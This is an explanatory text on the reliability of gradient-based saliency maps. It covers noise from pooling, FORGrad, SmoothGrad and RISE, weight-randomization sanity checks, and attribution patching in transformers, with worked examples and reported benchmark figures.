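In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues made the measurement closest to the theory. They added a small amount of noise to each image and recorded the largest change in its explanation. For the plain gradient, the change was 0.477 on a trained ResNet-50 and 0.336 on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. The maps are therefore less stable on the ResNet-50, but the measure is a distance between rescaled maps, not the correlation that the theory predicts. How badly the gradients of large trained networks shatter remains uncertain.

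### Pooling and striding

Some of the noise in image classifiers' gradients comes from max-pooling, which many classifiers use to shrink the image as it passes through the network. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each small block and discards the others, so on the backward pass the largest value receives the whole derivative and the others receive zero.

Suppose a block holds the values 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 and 0.47 and outputs the largest. The gradient is 1, 0, 0, 0, so gradient times input gives the first value a score of 0.50. Setting that value to zero lowers the output by only 0.01, because 0.49 takes its place. Setting all four to zero lowers the output by 0.50. If the first value drops by 0.02, the entire gradient moves to the second value. The gradient is accurate for extremely small changes to this block, but it is a very poor measure of the effect of removing a single value.

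Repeating this over the whole image produces a checkerboard of large and small derivatives. Average-pooling outputs the mean of the block, so each of the four values has a derivative of 0.25 and no checkerboard appears. Muzellec and colleagues found that high-frequency noise, which alternates quickly from pixel to pixel, jumped at each max-pooling step of ResNet50. The noise fell clearly when they replaced the max-pooling with average-pooling.

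Striding, which moves a filter across the image two or more pixels at a time, also adds noise. With a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time, every other pixel falls under two filter positions and the rest under one, so neighboring pixels have different derivatives even in a uniform image. In VGG16, max-pooling with a stride of 1 added less noise than with a stride of 2, but increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made no difference.

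Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether the high frequencies carry useful information. They used the gradient to predict the output for slightly altered images, then removed more and more of its high frequencies. For alterations of that size, the predictions were almost as accurate with most of the high frequencies removed, and far more accurate than those from scrambled gradients.

### Filtering the gradient

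Their remedy, FORGrad, is a low-pass filter. It converts the gradient into a sum of waves of different frequencies, removes those above a cut-off frequency, and converts the rest back into a map. They chose the cut-off for each combination of network and explanation method by trying many on 1,280 photographs and keeping the one with the highest insertion score minus deletion score. For gradient times input on ResNet50, the best cut-off kept only waves that repeat up to 10 times across the image.

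They then compared methods on another 1,280 photographs. Their second metric, μFidelity, blanks out random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in the output with the importance the explanation gives those pixels. The times in the table are for 100 maps on one graphics processor.

| Method on ResNet50 | Insertion minus deletion | After filtering | μFidelity, unfiltered | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
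| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 42.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 46.6 |
| Occlusion | 0.20 | – | 0.39 | 368 |
| Sobol | 0.34 | – | 0.47 | 578 |
| RISE | 0.41 | – | 0.34 | 626 |

The last three methods need only query access. RISE, the random masking method of Petsiuk and colleagues, has by far the best score in the first column, but it takes about 800 times as long as the plain gradient. Simple occlusion is barely better than the gradient.

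One likely reason for the gap between occlusion and RISE is redundancy, which also held back single-pixel occlusion on the handwritten zero. Take f = max(x₁, x₂) with both values at 1, along with a third feature that has no effect. Hiding x₁ alone changes nothing, and neither does hiding x₂ alone, so occlusion gives all three features a score of zero. RISE hides features in random combinations, and its score for feature i is:

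Sᵢ = Σ f(x with mask M) × Mᵢ / Σ Mᵢ

Mᵢ is 1 when the mask leaves feature i visible and 0 when the feature is hidden. If each feature has a 50% chance of being visible, x₁ and x₂ each score 1. The irrelevant feature scores 0.75, because at least one of the other two is visible three times out of four. RISE ranks all three correctly, but a feature that has no effect on the output can still get a high score, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

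RISE loses its advantage on μFidelity, scoring 0.34 against the plain gradient's 0.40. Muzellec and colleagues suspect that the metric is biased. When they scored random maps unrelated to the model, grainy maps got 0.31 and smooth ones got 0.14. RISE adds up coarse masks, so its maps are always smooth and the bias lowers its score. But the bias cannot be the whole explanation, because Sobol also perturbs many regions at once and has one of the two highest μFidelity scores.

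Random smooth maps scored about zero on insertion minus deletion, so smoothness alone does not explain RISE's score of 0.41. But deletion scores tend to favour methods that also work by masking pixels, which may account for part of RISE's lead.

The gains from filtering were less secure than they appear in the table. When the researchers filled the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros, filtered SmoothGrad dropped from 0.37 to 0.21, while RISE scored 0.34 and the filtered plain gradient stayed at 0.28. The choice of fill mattered as much as the filter. The filter also had an advantage because its cut-off was tuned for the same score later used to evaluate it, although on different photographs.

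The results also varied between networks. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional classifier, filtering raised the plain gradient's score from −0.01 to 0.06 but lowered the score of Integrated Gradients from 0.11 to 0.07, and RISE scored highest at 0.13. On a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling, filtering raised the plain gradient's score only from 0.09 to 0.10. Filtered Integrated Gradients scored highest there at 0.21, slightly ahead of RISE at 0.18. These 2024 results cover three image classifiers and don't support a general ranking of gradients and queries.

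### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad also reduces noise, but it does so by averaging gradients over slightly altered copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ ∇f(x + εₖ), for k = 1 to n

Each εₖ is a fresh sample of noise with standard deviation σ, usually drawn from a normal distribution. As the number of copies grows, the result approaches the gradient of a blurred version of f, whose output at each point is an average of f over the surrounding points. For the rippled line, the blurred slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x) × exp(−(1000σ)²/2), so the ripple disappears quickly as σ increases.

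| σ | Lowest slope | Highest slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | 11 |
| 0.001 | −5.07 | 7.07 |
| 0.002 | −0.35 | 2.35 |
| 0.003 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These values are for an unlimited number of copies. With σ = 0.01, individual slopes still range from −9 to 11, and an average of 25 of them has a typical error of about 1.4. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes 5,000 copies. Two queries one unit apart give the trend to within 0.02, but each pair covers only one feature, while SmoothGrad uses the same copies for every feature.

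On image classifiers, SmoothGrad often works well with far fewer copies. Kowsar and colleagues used 25 copies on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. On ResNet-50, the insertion score minus the deletion score was 0.48 for SmoothGrad, 0.18 for occlusion and 0.10 for the plain gradient. The order was the same on a vision transformer (0.26, 0.16 and 0.09) and on CLIP, which learned to match images with captions (0.29, 0.14 and 0.08). Kowsar and colleagues did not include RISE in the benchmark.

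This is better than the 0.23 that Muzellec and colleagues report for SmoothGrad without filtering, so the settings matter, as does the type of image. When Kowsar and colleagues explained a ResNet-50's classifications of blood cells, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient both scored 0.14.

The two groups also disagree about whether SmoothGrad makes explanations more stable. When Muzellec and colleagues added noise to the input of ResNet50, the SmoothGrad map changed by 0.22 on their scale and the plain gradient map by 0.67. Kowsar and colleagues found the opposite, with changes of 0.773 for SmoothGrad and 0.477 for the plain gradient. Their different scales do not explain the reversed order. It may arise because SmoothGrad draws fresh noise for each map, so two maps of the same image can differ when each averages only a few noisy copies.

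### What smoothing costs

Smoothing can also remove behaviour that matters. Suppose an alarm score is 0 until x reaches 0.50, rises to 1 by the time x is 0.51, and stays there. The true slope is 100 between those two points and zero everywhere else. After blurring with σ = 0.1, the slope is about 4 at the centre of the rise and still about 2.5 at x = 0.6. The smoothed explanation makes a sharp threshold look like a gradual response, which could mislead someone who needs to know how close the input is to setting off the alarm.

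Mehrpanah and colleagues tried to measure this cost. A gradient amplifies high frequencies, because the slope of a ripple is proportional to its frequency. Averaging over noise suppresses them. SmoothGrad therefore keeps mainly a middle band of frequencies and explains a blurred stand-in for the model, which they call a surrogate. They define the explanation gap between a model f and its surrogate g as:

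gap = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇g(x)‖² dx, over the training data

Most surrogates exist only implicitly, so in practice the researchers measure how much a method changes the map's average spatial frequency. In a small ReLU network, the average frequency was 0.390 for the plain gradient and 0.286 for SmoothGrad, a gap of 0.104 in scaled units. The gap was much smaller in larger networks trained on ImageNet, at 0.017 for ResNet50 and 0.001 for a vision transformer.

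The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so the gap measures how far other explanations depart from the gradient, as if the gradient were correct. By this standard, a slope of 11 perfectly explains the rippled line at x = 0 and SmoothGrad's answer of 1 is unfaithful, even though 1 predicts the effect of changing x by a whole unit far better. The gap is useful for measuring how much a method has altered the gradient, but it doesn't show which map better predicts the effect of removing pixels. The frequency version also can't detect when a map has been shifted sideways, because the shift leaves its frequencies unchanged, so a map that highlights the wrong part of the image could still have a gap of zero.

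Mehrpanah and colleagues also tested training the network with a rounded version of the ReLU, which smooths gradients without a surrogate. The average frequency of the plain gradient fell from 0.390 to 0.202, and applying SmoothGrad to this network added a gap of only 0.005. However, the more rounded networks were less accurate when trained to completion. Retraining also produces a different model, so it does not help explain one that already exists.

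Muzellec and colleagues treat the fine detail in a gradient as noise, while Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that it reflects sharp changes in the network's function and note that classifiers sometimes depend on individual pixels. Both views fit the max-pooling example, where the derivative belongs to a single pixel for extremely small changes but is little help in predicting what happens when a region disappears. Filtering or smoothing is reasonable for predicting the effect of removing an object from a photograph, but riskier for finding the smallest change that would alter the model's answer.

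### Testing for noise

The most direct test is to compare the gradient at an input with gradients at nearby points. These points are made by adding random noise to the input, perhaps twenty times, with the noise small enough that the output barely changes. If the correlations between the new gradients and the original are close to 1, the original gradient describes the whole neighbourhood, but if they are close to zero, it describes only the exact input. Repeating the test at several noise levels shows how far from the input the gradient can be trusted.

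Gradients can agree across nearby inputs and still mislead. In the flat part of a saturated function, for example, they are all zero. Comparing the predicted change in output with the actual change, as in the sweep test for saturation, is therefore a useful additional check. For the rippled line at x = 0, the gradient predicts that raising x by 0.1 will raise the output by 1.1, but the actual rise is about 0.095.

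For images, the map's frequency spectrum gives further evidence. It shows the strength of the map's Fourier components at each frequency, averaged over all directions. If the spectrum stays high at high frequencies, scores change sharply from one pixel to the next. A checkerboard pattern with the same spacing as a pooling or striding step suggests that the architecture is the cause, especially if an untrained copy of the network also produces it.

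Strong high frequencies do not prove that the detail is meaningless, so the next step is to filter them out and check whether the map better predicts the effects of removing parts of the input. Filtering the gradient before building the explanation works best. For SmoothGrad on ResNet50, Muzellec and colleagues got a score of 0.37 this way, but only 0.32 when they filtered the finished map.

### Steps with no usable derivative

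Some researchers use "shattered gradients" for a different problem, in which part of the calculation has no useful derivative. Rounding is a simple case. Suppose a system rounds x to the nearest eighth and multiplies the result by 3. If x is 0.6, it rounds to 0.625 and the output is 1.875. The gradient is zero because the output is flat between jumps, but setting x to zero lowers the output by 1.875. The same problem occurs when a system compresses an image, turns a score into a yes or no, or selects the most likely word before continuing.

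Smoothing the gradients does not help here, because the average of many zeros is still zero. Integrated Gradients also gives zero, because the jumps add nothing to its sum of slopes. Its completeness check does reveal the problem, since the scores add up to 0 but the output changed by 1.875.

Queries can still measure the effect if the step is large enough. Raising x from 0.6 to 0.61 doesn't change the output, but raising it by 0.125 increases the output by 0.375, a slope of 3. Queries alone can also be used to estimate the slope of the blurred function, by averaging f(x + ε) × ε/σ² over many samples of normally distributed noise ε. With σ = 0.1, the expected result is within 0.001 of 3.

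A developer with gradient access can instead treat the rounding step as a straight line on the backward pass. This often gives a useful slope, and here it gives exactly 3. But that slope describes a modified system, so the developer needs to check its predictions by querying the real one.

Both kinds of shattering produce the same warning sign when researchers test a classifier's security by searching for small input changes that make it give the wrong answer. A search that uses gradients has more information than one that can only query the classifier, so it should do at least as well with a similar amount of effort. If the query-based search succeeds more often, researchers usually suspect that the gradients are noisy, flat or missing, and that the classifier is less secure than the gradient-based test suggested.

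## Testing whether a saliency map depends on the model's weights

An unreliable saliency map is easier to spot when it is noisy than when it cleanly traces the outline of a bird. An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, draws a similar outline without using a model, so a clean outline doesn't show that the map depends on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the weight-randomization test, which replaces a network's weights with random numbers and checks whether the map changes. It should change if it explains what the network learned, because the weights hold everything learned in training.

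One example is a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. A popular method called Guided Backpropagation produced practically the same map for the trained network as for a copy with completely random weights. The random copy cannot estimate anyone's age, so the map could not have shown how the trained network does it.

### How to run the test

1. Compute the map for one input and one class on the trained model.
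2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random values like those the network started from. Compute the map again for the same input and class.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well and compute the map again. Continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

Researchers usually compare saliency maps using signed rank correlation, absolute rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM). Signed rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map from the most negative score to the most positive and measures how well the two rankings agree. Absolute rank correlation drops the minus signs before ranking. SSIM compares the average, spread and pattern of the scores in small patches. All three measures equal 1 for identical maps. To find their values for unrelated maps, Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps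 of 50 photographs with random noise, and the average for each measure was within 0.001 of zero.

They also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others unchanged, to show which layers the map depends on. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, recommends repeating the randomization several times, in case two maps are similar by chance.

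The test requires overwriting the weights, which neither query access nor intervention access allows. Someone who can only query a model can still test the explanation method on a public model with a similar architecture.

In a companion test, the tester shuffles the labels of the training images, trains a second network of the same design on them, and compares its maps with those of the normal network. Adebayo and colleagues trained the second network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 per cent of its training images. It could only do this by memorizing them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. If a map is the same for both networks, it cannot explain the relationship between images and labels. This test requires a full training run, but both networks in the comparison have trained weights.

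### Which methods passed

Two further methods need a short introduction. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, which produces a stack of small feature maps Aᵏ. It weights each feature map by its average gradient and adds them up:

αₖ = average of ∂f/∂Aᵏ over all positions

map = ReLU(Σ αₖAᵏ)

The result is a coarse map of regions, with no negative scores. Guided Backpropagation gives much finer detail. It runs the ordinary backward pass but sets negative signals to zero at each ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies these two maps pixel by pixel.

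Adebayo and colleagues tested these and other methods on Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and on small networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They randomized Inception v3's weights in 17 blocks.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
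| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but still highlights most of the digit |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | – |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Outline of the object remains, but signed correlation falls to about zero | Signs change, but the outline remains |

The clearest failures are therefore methods that alter the backward rule, while the true gradient passes. Grad-CAM passes less clearly, because its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed as high as that of the two guided methods. This may be because two coarse, smooth maps can look alike even when they rank the regions differently.

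A map can also pass the test and still resemble the image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the SmoothGrad map in the original experiment changes a great deal but turns into a noisy edge map instead of pure noise. Adebayo and colleagues explain this using a network with a single convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which ReLUs around it are active. Uniform areas have the same pattern of active ReLUs throughout and edges have a different one, so edges appear in the gradient even if the weights are random.

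### Why Guided Backpropagation barely changes

Setting negative signals to zero removes part of the model from the explanation. An example is f = ReLU(x) − a × ReLU(2x) at x = 1, where a is a positive weight.

| a | Gradient | Effect of setting x to 0 | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 10 | −19 | −19 | 1 |

The signal that reaches the second ReLU is −a, so Guided Backpropagation sets it to zero however large a is. The score stays at 1 even when x lowers the output.

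This explains why some weights have no effect on the map, but not why the map looks like the photograph. To explain the resemblance, Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel, which found that Guided Backpropagation partially recovers the input under certain conditions, including when the weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution.

A network with one hidden layer of many random ReLUs shows how this happens. A unit is active only if its weights have a positive dot product with the image, so the weight patterns of the active units all resemble the image slightly. The plain gradient adds these patterns with both positive and negative multipliers, and the resemblance cancels out. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the patterns with positive multipliers, so the resemblance builds up. With 100 pixels, 10,000 units and normally distributed weights, the cosine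 similarity between the Guided Backpropagation map and the image is about 0.95, where 1 means the same pattern. For the plain gradient, the similarity averages zero and is usually between about -0.1 and 0.1.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion under milder assumptions. Its theory also covers random weights that are not normally distributed and other altered backward rules.

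### When every class gets the same map

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, uses one of those other rules. It starts with the output score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. A version called the z⁺ rule passes back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) proves that, apart from special cases, a long product of such matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix, whose columns are all multiples of one another.

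In an example with two classes and two pixels, every layer turns a signal (a, b) into (3a + 2b, a + 2b). The explanation of class A starts from (1, 0) and that of class B from (0, 1).

| Layers | Pixel 1's share of the map, class A | Pixel 1's share of the map, class B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 65.6% |
| 4 | 66.8% | 66.4% |

After four layers, the two classes have practically the same map. Randomizing the top layers' weights has equally little effect, because it changes only the signal entering the lower layers, which turn almost any signal into the same pattern. That pattern depends mainly on the layers nearest the input, so the map may not change until the randomization reaches them. Guided Backpropagation also multiplies by negative weights, so this proof does not apply to it directly.

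### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients do not change the backward rule, but they multiply the result by the image. Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Pixel | Slope, trained | Slope, random | Score, trained | Score, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −4 | −4 |

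The absolute scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in both cases, so the absolute rank correlation is 1. The signed rank correlation is only 0.2, and it averages zero over all possible random signs. A map that shows only the size of the scores therefore reproduces the image. Real slopes also vary in size, but Adebayo and colleagues found that the image still dominated the map when they replaced the gradient with random numbers, especially for images with a lot of black background.

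In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured how much of the similarity comes from this multiplication. On an Inception network, Integrated Gradients without the multiplier looked random from the third randomized layer on, and its SSIM was almost half the value with the multiplier. They recommend computing the map with and without the multiplier.

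They also tested BERT, a language model, after training it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Integrated Gradients explanations changed with or without the multiplier, and their median similarity to the original explanation was close to zero. A word's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers in its embedding, so positive and negative values cancel, and an embedding has no visible outline to preserve. This result is encouraging for text, but it comes from one small classifier and may not carry over to the much larger models that generate text.

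The retained outline may also be correct. With a black baseline, a black pixel contributes nothing to the output of any model, trained or random, so the outline is not evidence of what the model has learned.

### Do perturbation maps have to pass?

Occlusion scores are differences between outputs, so they depend only on the function the network computes. Doubling the weights going into a ReLU and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so its occlusion map should not change. Randomizing every layer almost always produces a different function, so the scores will change, but the map may still look similar.

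In a linear model with random weights, replacing pixel i with a baseline of zero gives it a score of wᵢxᵢ, the same as gradient times input. The absolute occlusion map therefore follows the image just as the absolute gradient-times-input map does. If the tester blacks out pixels in an image of a white digit on a black background, only the digit's pixels can receive a nonzero score, even if the network is random. The correlation between signed maps will reveal the change in the model. A second baseline, such as mid-grey, may also reveal it, because background pixels can then receive scores too.

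*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) warns that even a perturbation method that only queries the model can have something like edge detection built in, and would then give similar maps for every model. The paper tests its own method, which uses random masks to explain a model's embeddings. With 1,000 masks, the visible structure disappeared as soon as the first layer was randomized, whether randomization started from the top or the bottom of the network, and correlations with the original map were low.

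*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) found that its maps also became less similar as more of the classifier's layers were randomized. Both papers report that the methods they introduced passed the test. Perturbation maps can therefore pass, but masking methods vary a lot, so a particular occlusion set-up still needs its own test.

### Does the result depend on the task?

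Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the original tasks made explanation methods likely to fail the test. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a correct map highlights the digit. If a random network's map also highlights the digit, the two maps will agree even if the explanation method works. Photographs with a single object in the centre could cause the same problem.

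They designed tasks in which the right map should differ from a random network's map. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted only the espresso in the trained network but highlighted both photographs in a random one. In another task, they removed the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the removal. For an intact digit, this network's Guided Backpropagation map clearly differed from a random network's.

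These experiments refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never responds to what a model has learned. However, they rely on looking at example maps, and the network in the espresso task was right only about 77 per cent of the time. They also don't make the X-ray map useful, because even if it happens to highlight the right bones, it would have looked the same without any training.

The model being tested also matters. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested networks that find objects in a picture and draw boxes around them. They used six visual criteria to score how each map changed, such as whether the map from the network with random weights looked like an edge drawing.

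| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

A higher score means the map depended more on the weights. Adding SmoothGrad to either method did not change its score. EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation has no signals to remove and returns the gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the random network produced a checkerboard pattern that raised the SSIM. The scores are subjective and come from only 15 detections, but they show why a method's result on one architecture may not hold for another.

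### What top-down randomization leaves in place

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that two kinds of test gave opposite results. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly on weight randomization, but much better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients at identifying regions whose removal lowers the output. The removal test used three image classifiers and 1,000 photographs, and replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph with blurred copies.

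Some of that advantage may come from the blur, which removes edges and texture but hardly changes smooth areas. A map that marks edges therefore tends to score better, whether or not it depends on the weights. Running the same test on a plain edge detector would show how large this effect is.

Binder and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the order of randomization. When only the top layers are randomized, the lower layers keep their trained weights. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass in the image, the layers above them cannot respond to it either. A faithful map should therefore leave the grass blank before and after randomization.

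Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues consider a unit with random weights that receives equal numbers of large and small activations, with the large ones ten times the size of the small ones. They prove that if the large group contributes positively, the chance that the small group contributes at least as much is only about 3 per cent. The chance rises to 25 per cent if there are 100 times as many small activations as large ones, so this effect depends on the network.

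Skip connections preserve even more, because they carry much of the signal around a randomized layer. In ResNet-34, randomizing one layer near the output left the logits strongly correlated with their original values, so a faithful explanation should hardly change. Recording the model's outputs at every step therefore helps, since a stable map is suspicious only if the outputs have changed. Randomizing layers starting with those nearest the input, or comparing only the original network with a completely random one, avoids much of the problem.

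### How noise helps a map pass

The similarity measures also favour noisy maps. For a patch with scores A in one map and B in the other, SSIM is:

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

μ is an average, σ² a variance, σ_AB the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If A and B are unrelated noise, their covariance is about zero, so the second fraction and the SSIM are both close to zero. Since a low SSIM counts as a good result, a method that outputs new random numbers each time, without using the model, gets an almost perfect score.

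Binder and colleagues argue that shattered gradients benefit in the same way, because noise makes any two of their maps dissimilar. The gradient may therefore have done well in the original test partly because it is noisy. Running the earlier noise test on the trained model is a simple control for this. If the trained model's maps for two almost identical inputs have a similarity of only 0.3, a similarity of 0.2 between maps from before and after randomization is weak evidence that the map depends on the weights.

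Discarding the signs can bias the test in the other direction. Binder and colleagues cite a reply in which Sundararajan and Taly showed that Integrated Gradients passes when the test uses signed scores. This fits the drop in signed correlation in Adebayo and colleagues' own results. Binder and colleagues do not dispute that explanations should respond to a model's weights, but they conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects an explanation and should not be used to rank methods that pass.

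### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Their smooth version reduces noise before comparing the maps. Like SmoothGrad, it averages each network's maps over N slightly noisy copies of the input, and it then computes the similarity ρ of the two averages:

score = ρ((1/N) Σ eᵢ, (1/N) Σ êᵢ)

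Each eᵢ is a map from the trained network, and each êᵢ is a map from the randomized one. The results stabilized at about N = 50. This change hurt the gradient methods most, which supports the claim that noise had been helping them, and it barely affected Guided Backpropagation. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so such noise explains only a small part of the original differences.

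The efficient version drops pairwise similarity. It sorts the scores of a map into bins and computes the entropy ξ, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins:

ξ = −Σ p log p

score = (ξ after randomization − ξ before) / ξ before

Here p is the fraction of pixels in a bin. If a map has 90 per cent of its pixels in one bin and 10 per cent in another, its entropy is 0.325. If randomization makes the split equal, the entropy rises to 0.693 and the score is 1.13. A positive score is good because a random network's map should be less orderly. This test needs only two maps and does not depend on the order of the layers, but it ignores where the values are in the map. If a highlight moves from the dog's face to the wall behind it, the entropy stays the same and the score is zero, although the map has changed.

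The efficient version changed the rankings considerably and moved Guided Backpropagation above the gradient. No method was best in all four combinations of network and data. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a version of LRP ranked slightly below random maps. Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests themselves on a scale from 0 to 1. The original test and both revisions scored between 0.52 and 0.74. The revisions generally scored higher than the original, but the difference was not always statistically significant.

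All the methods they tested changed at least somewhat under randomization, so they conclude that all pass the yes-or-no version of the test. The apparent contradiction with the original result for Guided Backpropagation is mostly a disagreement about how much change to require. A very small change shows that the weights have some effect, but it would not help someone looking for a fault in the model by eye.

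### What a pass or a failure supports

Failing the test is strong evidence against a saliency map when the signed map stays nearly the same after all the model's weights are randomized, over several random draws, while the model's outputs change. Such a map cannot show what the model learned, so it should not be used to look for bugs or bias in the model. It may still reflect the architecture, which randomizing the weights does not change. If the map stays similar only in absolute scores, or only while the lower layers are intact, the problem may lie in the test, which should then be repeated with signed scores and all the weights randomized.

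Passing the test is much weaker evidence about a method than failing it. If a method reversed the sign of every gradient value, its map would change exactly as much as the gradient does when the weights change, but it would present evidence for a class as evidence against it. The gradient can also pass on a network where it is zero for a saturated feature. Choosing between maps that both pass requires other evidence, such as the measured effect of removing the features they highlight or a test on a model built to have a known answer.

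## Why gradients mispredict ablations inside a language model

Researchers can directly check a gradient score inside a language model by replacing the activation it describes and rerunning the model. These checks show that gradient scores often identify the right components but can be near zero for a component with a large effect. Explaining why requires a short description of the transformer, the design used in most current language models.

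### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position. The list starts as the token's embedding, and each layer reads it and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a logit for every possible next token. An early component can therefore affect the output directly, through the numbers it adds to the stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute.

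Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP consists of many neurons and works on one position at a time. Attention heads move information between positions. At every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a short list of numbers. Multiplying the query at position i by the key at position j, number by number, and adding up the results gives a score sᵢⱼ, apart from a constant scaling factor. The softmax then turns the scores for position i into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

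aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The head's output at position i is the average of the values at the positions it can attend to, weighted by these attention weights.

### Activation patching and its estimate

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in some chosen detail. One pair from Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, names a city and leaves the model to supply the country. The clean prompt names Barcelona, so the answer is Spain, and the other prompt names Beijing, so the answer is China. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then reruns it on the Barcelona prompt with one component's activation copied from the Beijing run. If "Spain" becomes much less likely, the component was carrying information about the city. The effect of component n is:

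I(n) = L(clean run with n replaced by n′) − L(clean run)

Here n′ is the component's value on the other prompt, and L is a number computed from the output, such as the logit for "Spain" minus the logit for "China". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the technique, including causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis. Some researchers patch in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the run on the other prompt. This tests whether a component is enough to restore the clean answer, rather than whether the answer depends on it.

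Patching requires a separate rerun of the model for each component. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so patching them all would take that many reruns.

Attribution patching replaces the reruns with a gradient:

Î(n) = (n′ − n) · ∂L/∂n

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, and the gradient comes from the clean run. The formula is gradient times input, with the change in the activation replacing the input. Two forward passes supply n and n′ for every component, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients. Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the technique, estimates the speedup for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching every head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 reruns. Attribution patching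 takes about as much computation as four forward passes, so it is roughly 30,000 times faster.

The choice of L matters more for the gradient than for the real patch. Some researchers measure a patch by the KL divergence between the patched and original outputs, which is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. The divergence is therefore at its minimum on the unpatched run, where its gradient is zero. Attribution patching then gives every component a score of zero, as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. *How to use and interpret activation patching* notes that a log probability can also saturate, and favours the difference between two logits.

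### Saturated attention

Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two positions. The weight on the first is the sigmoid of the gap between the two scores. At a gap of 6, as with the saturated gate described earlier, the weight is 0.9975 and its slope is 0.0025. If patching the query moves the gap to −2, the weight falls to 0.119, a drop of 0.878. The gradient predicts a drop of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.020, about 45 times too small.

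| Gap before | Gap after | True change in weight | Change predicted by the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2 | −0.878 | −0.020 |
| −2 | 6 | +0.878 | +0.840 |
| 0 | 8 | +0.500 | +2.000 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.122 | −0.118 |

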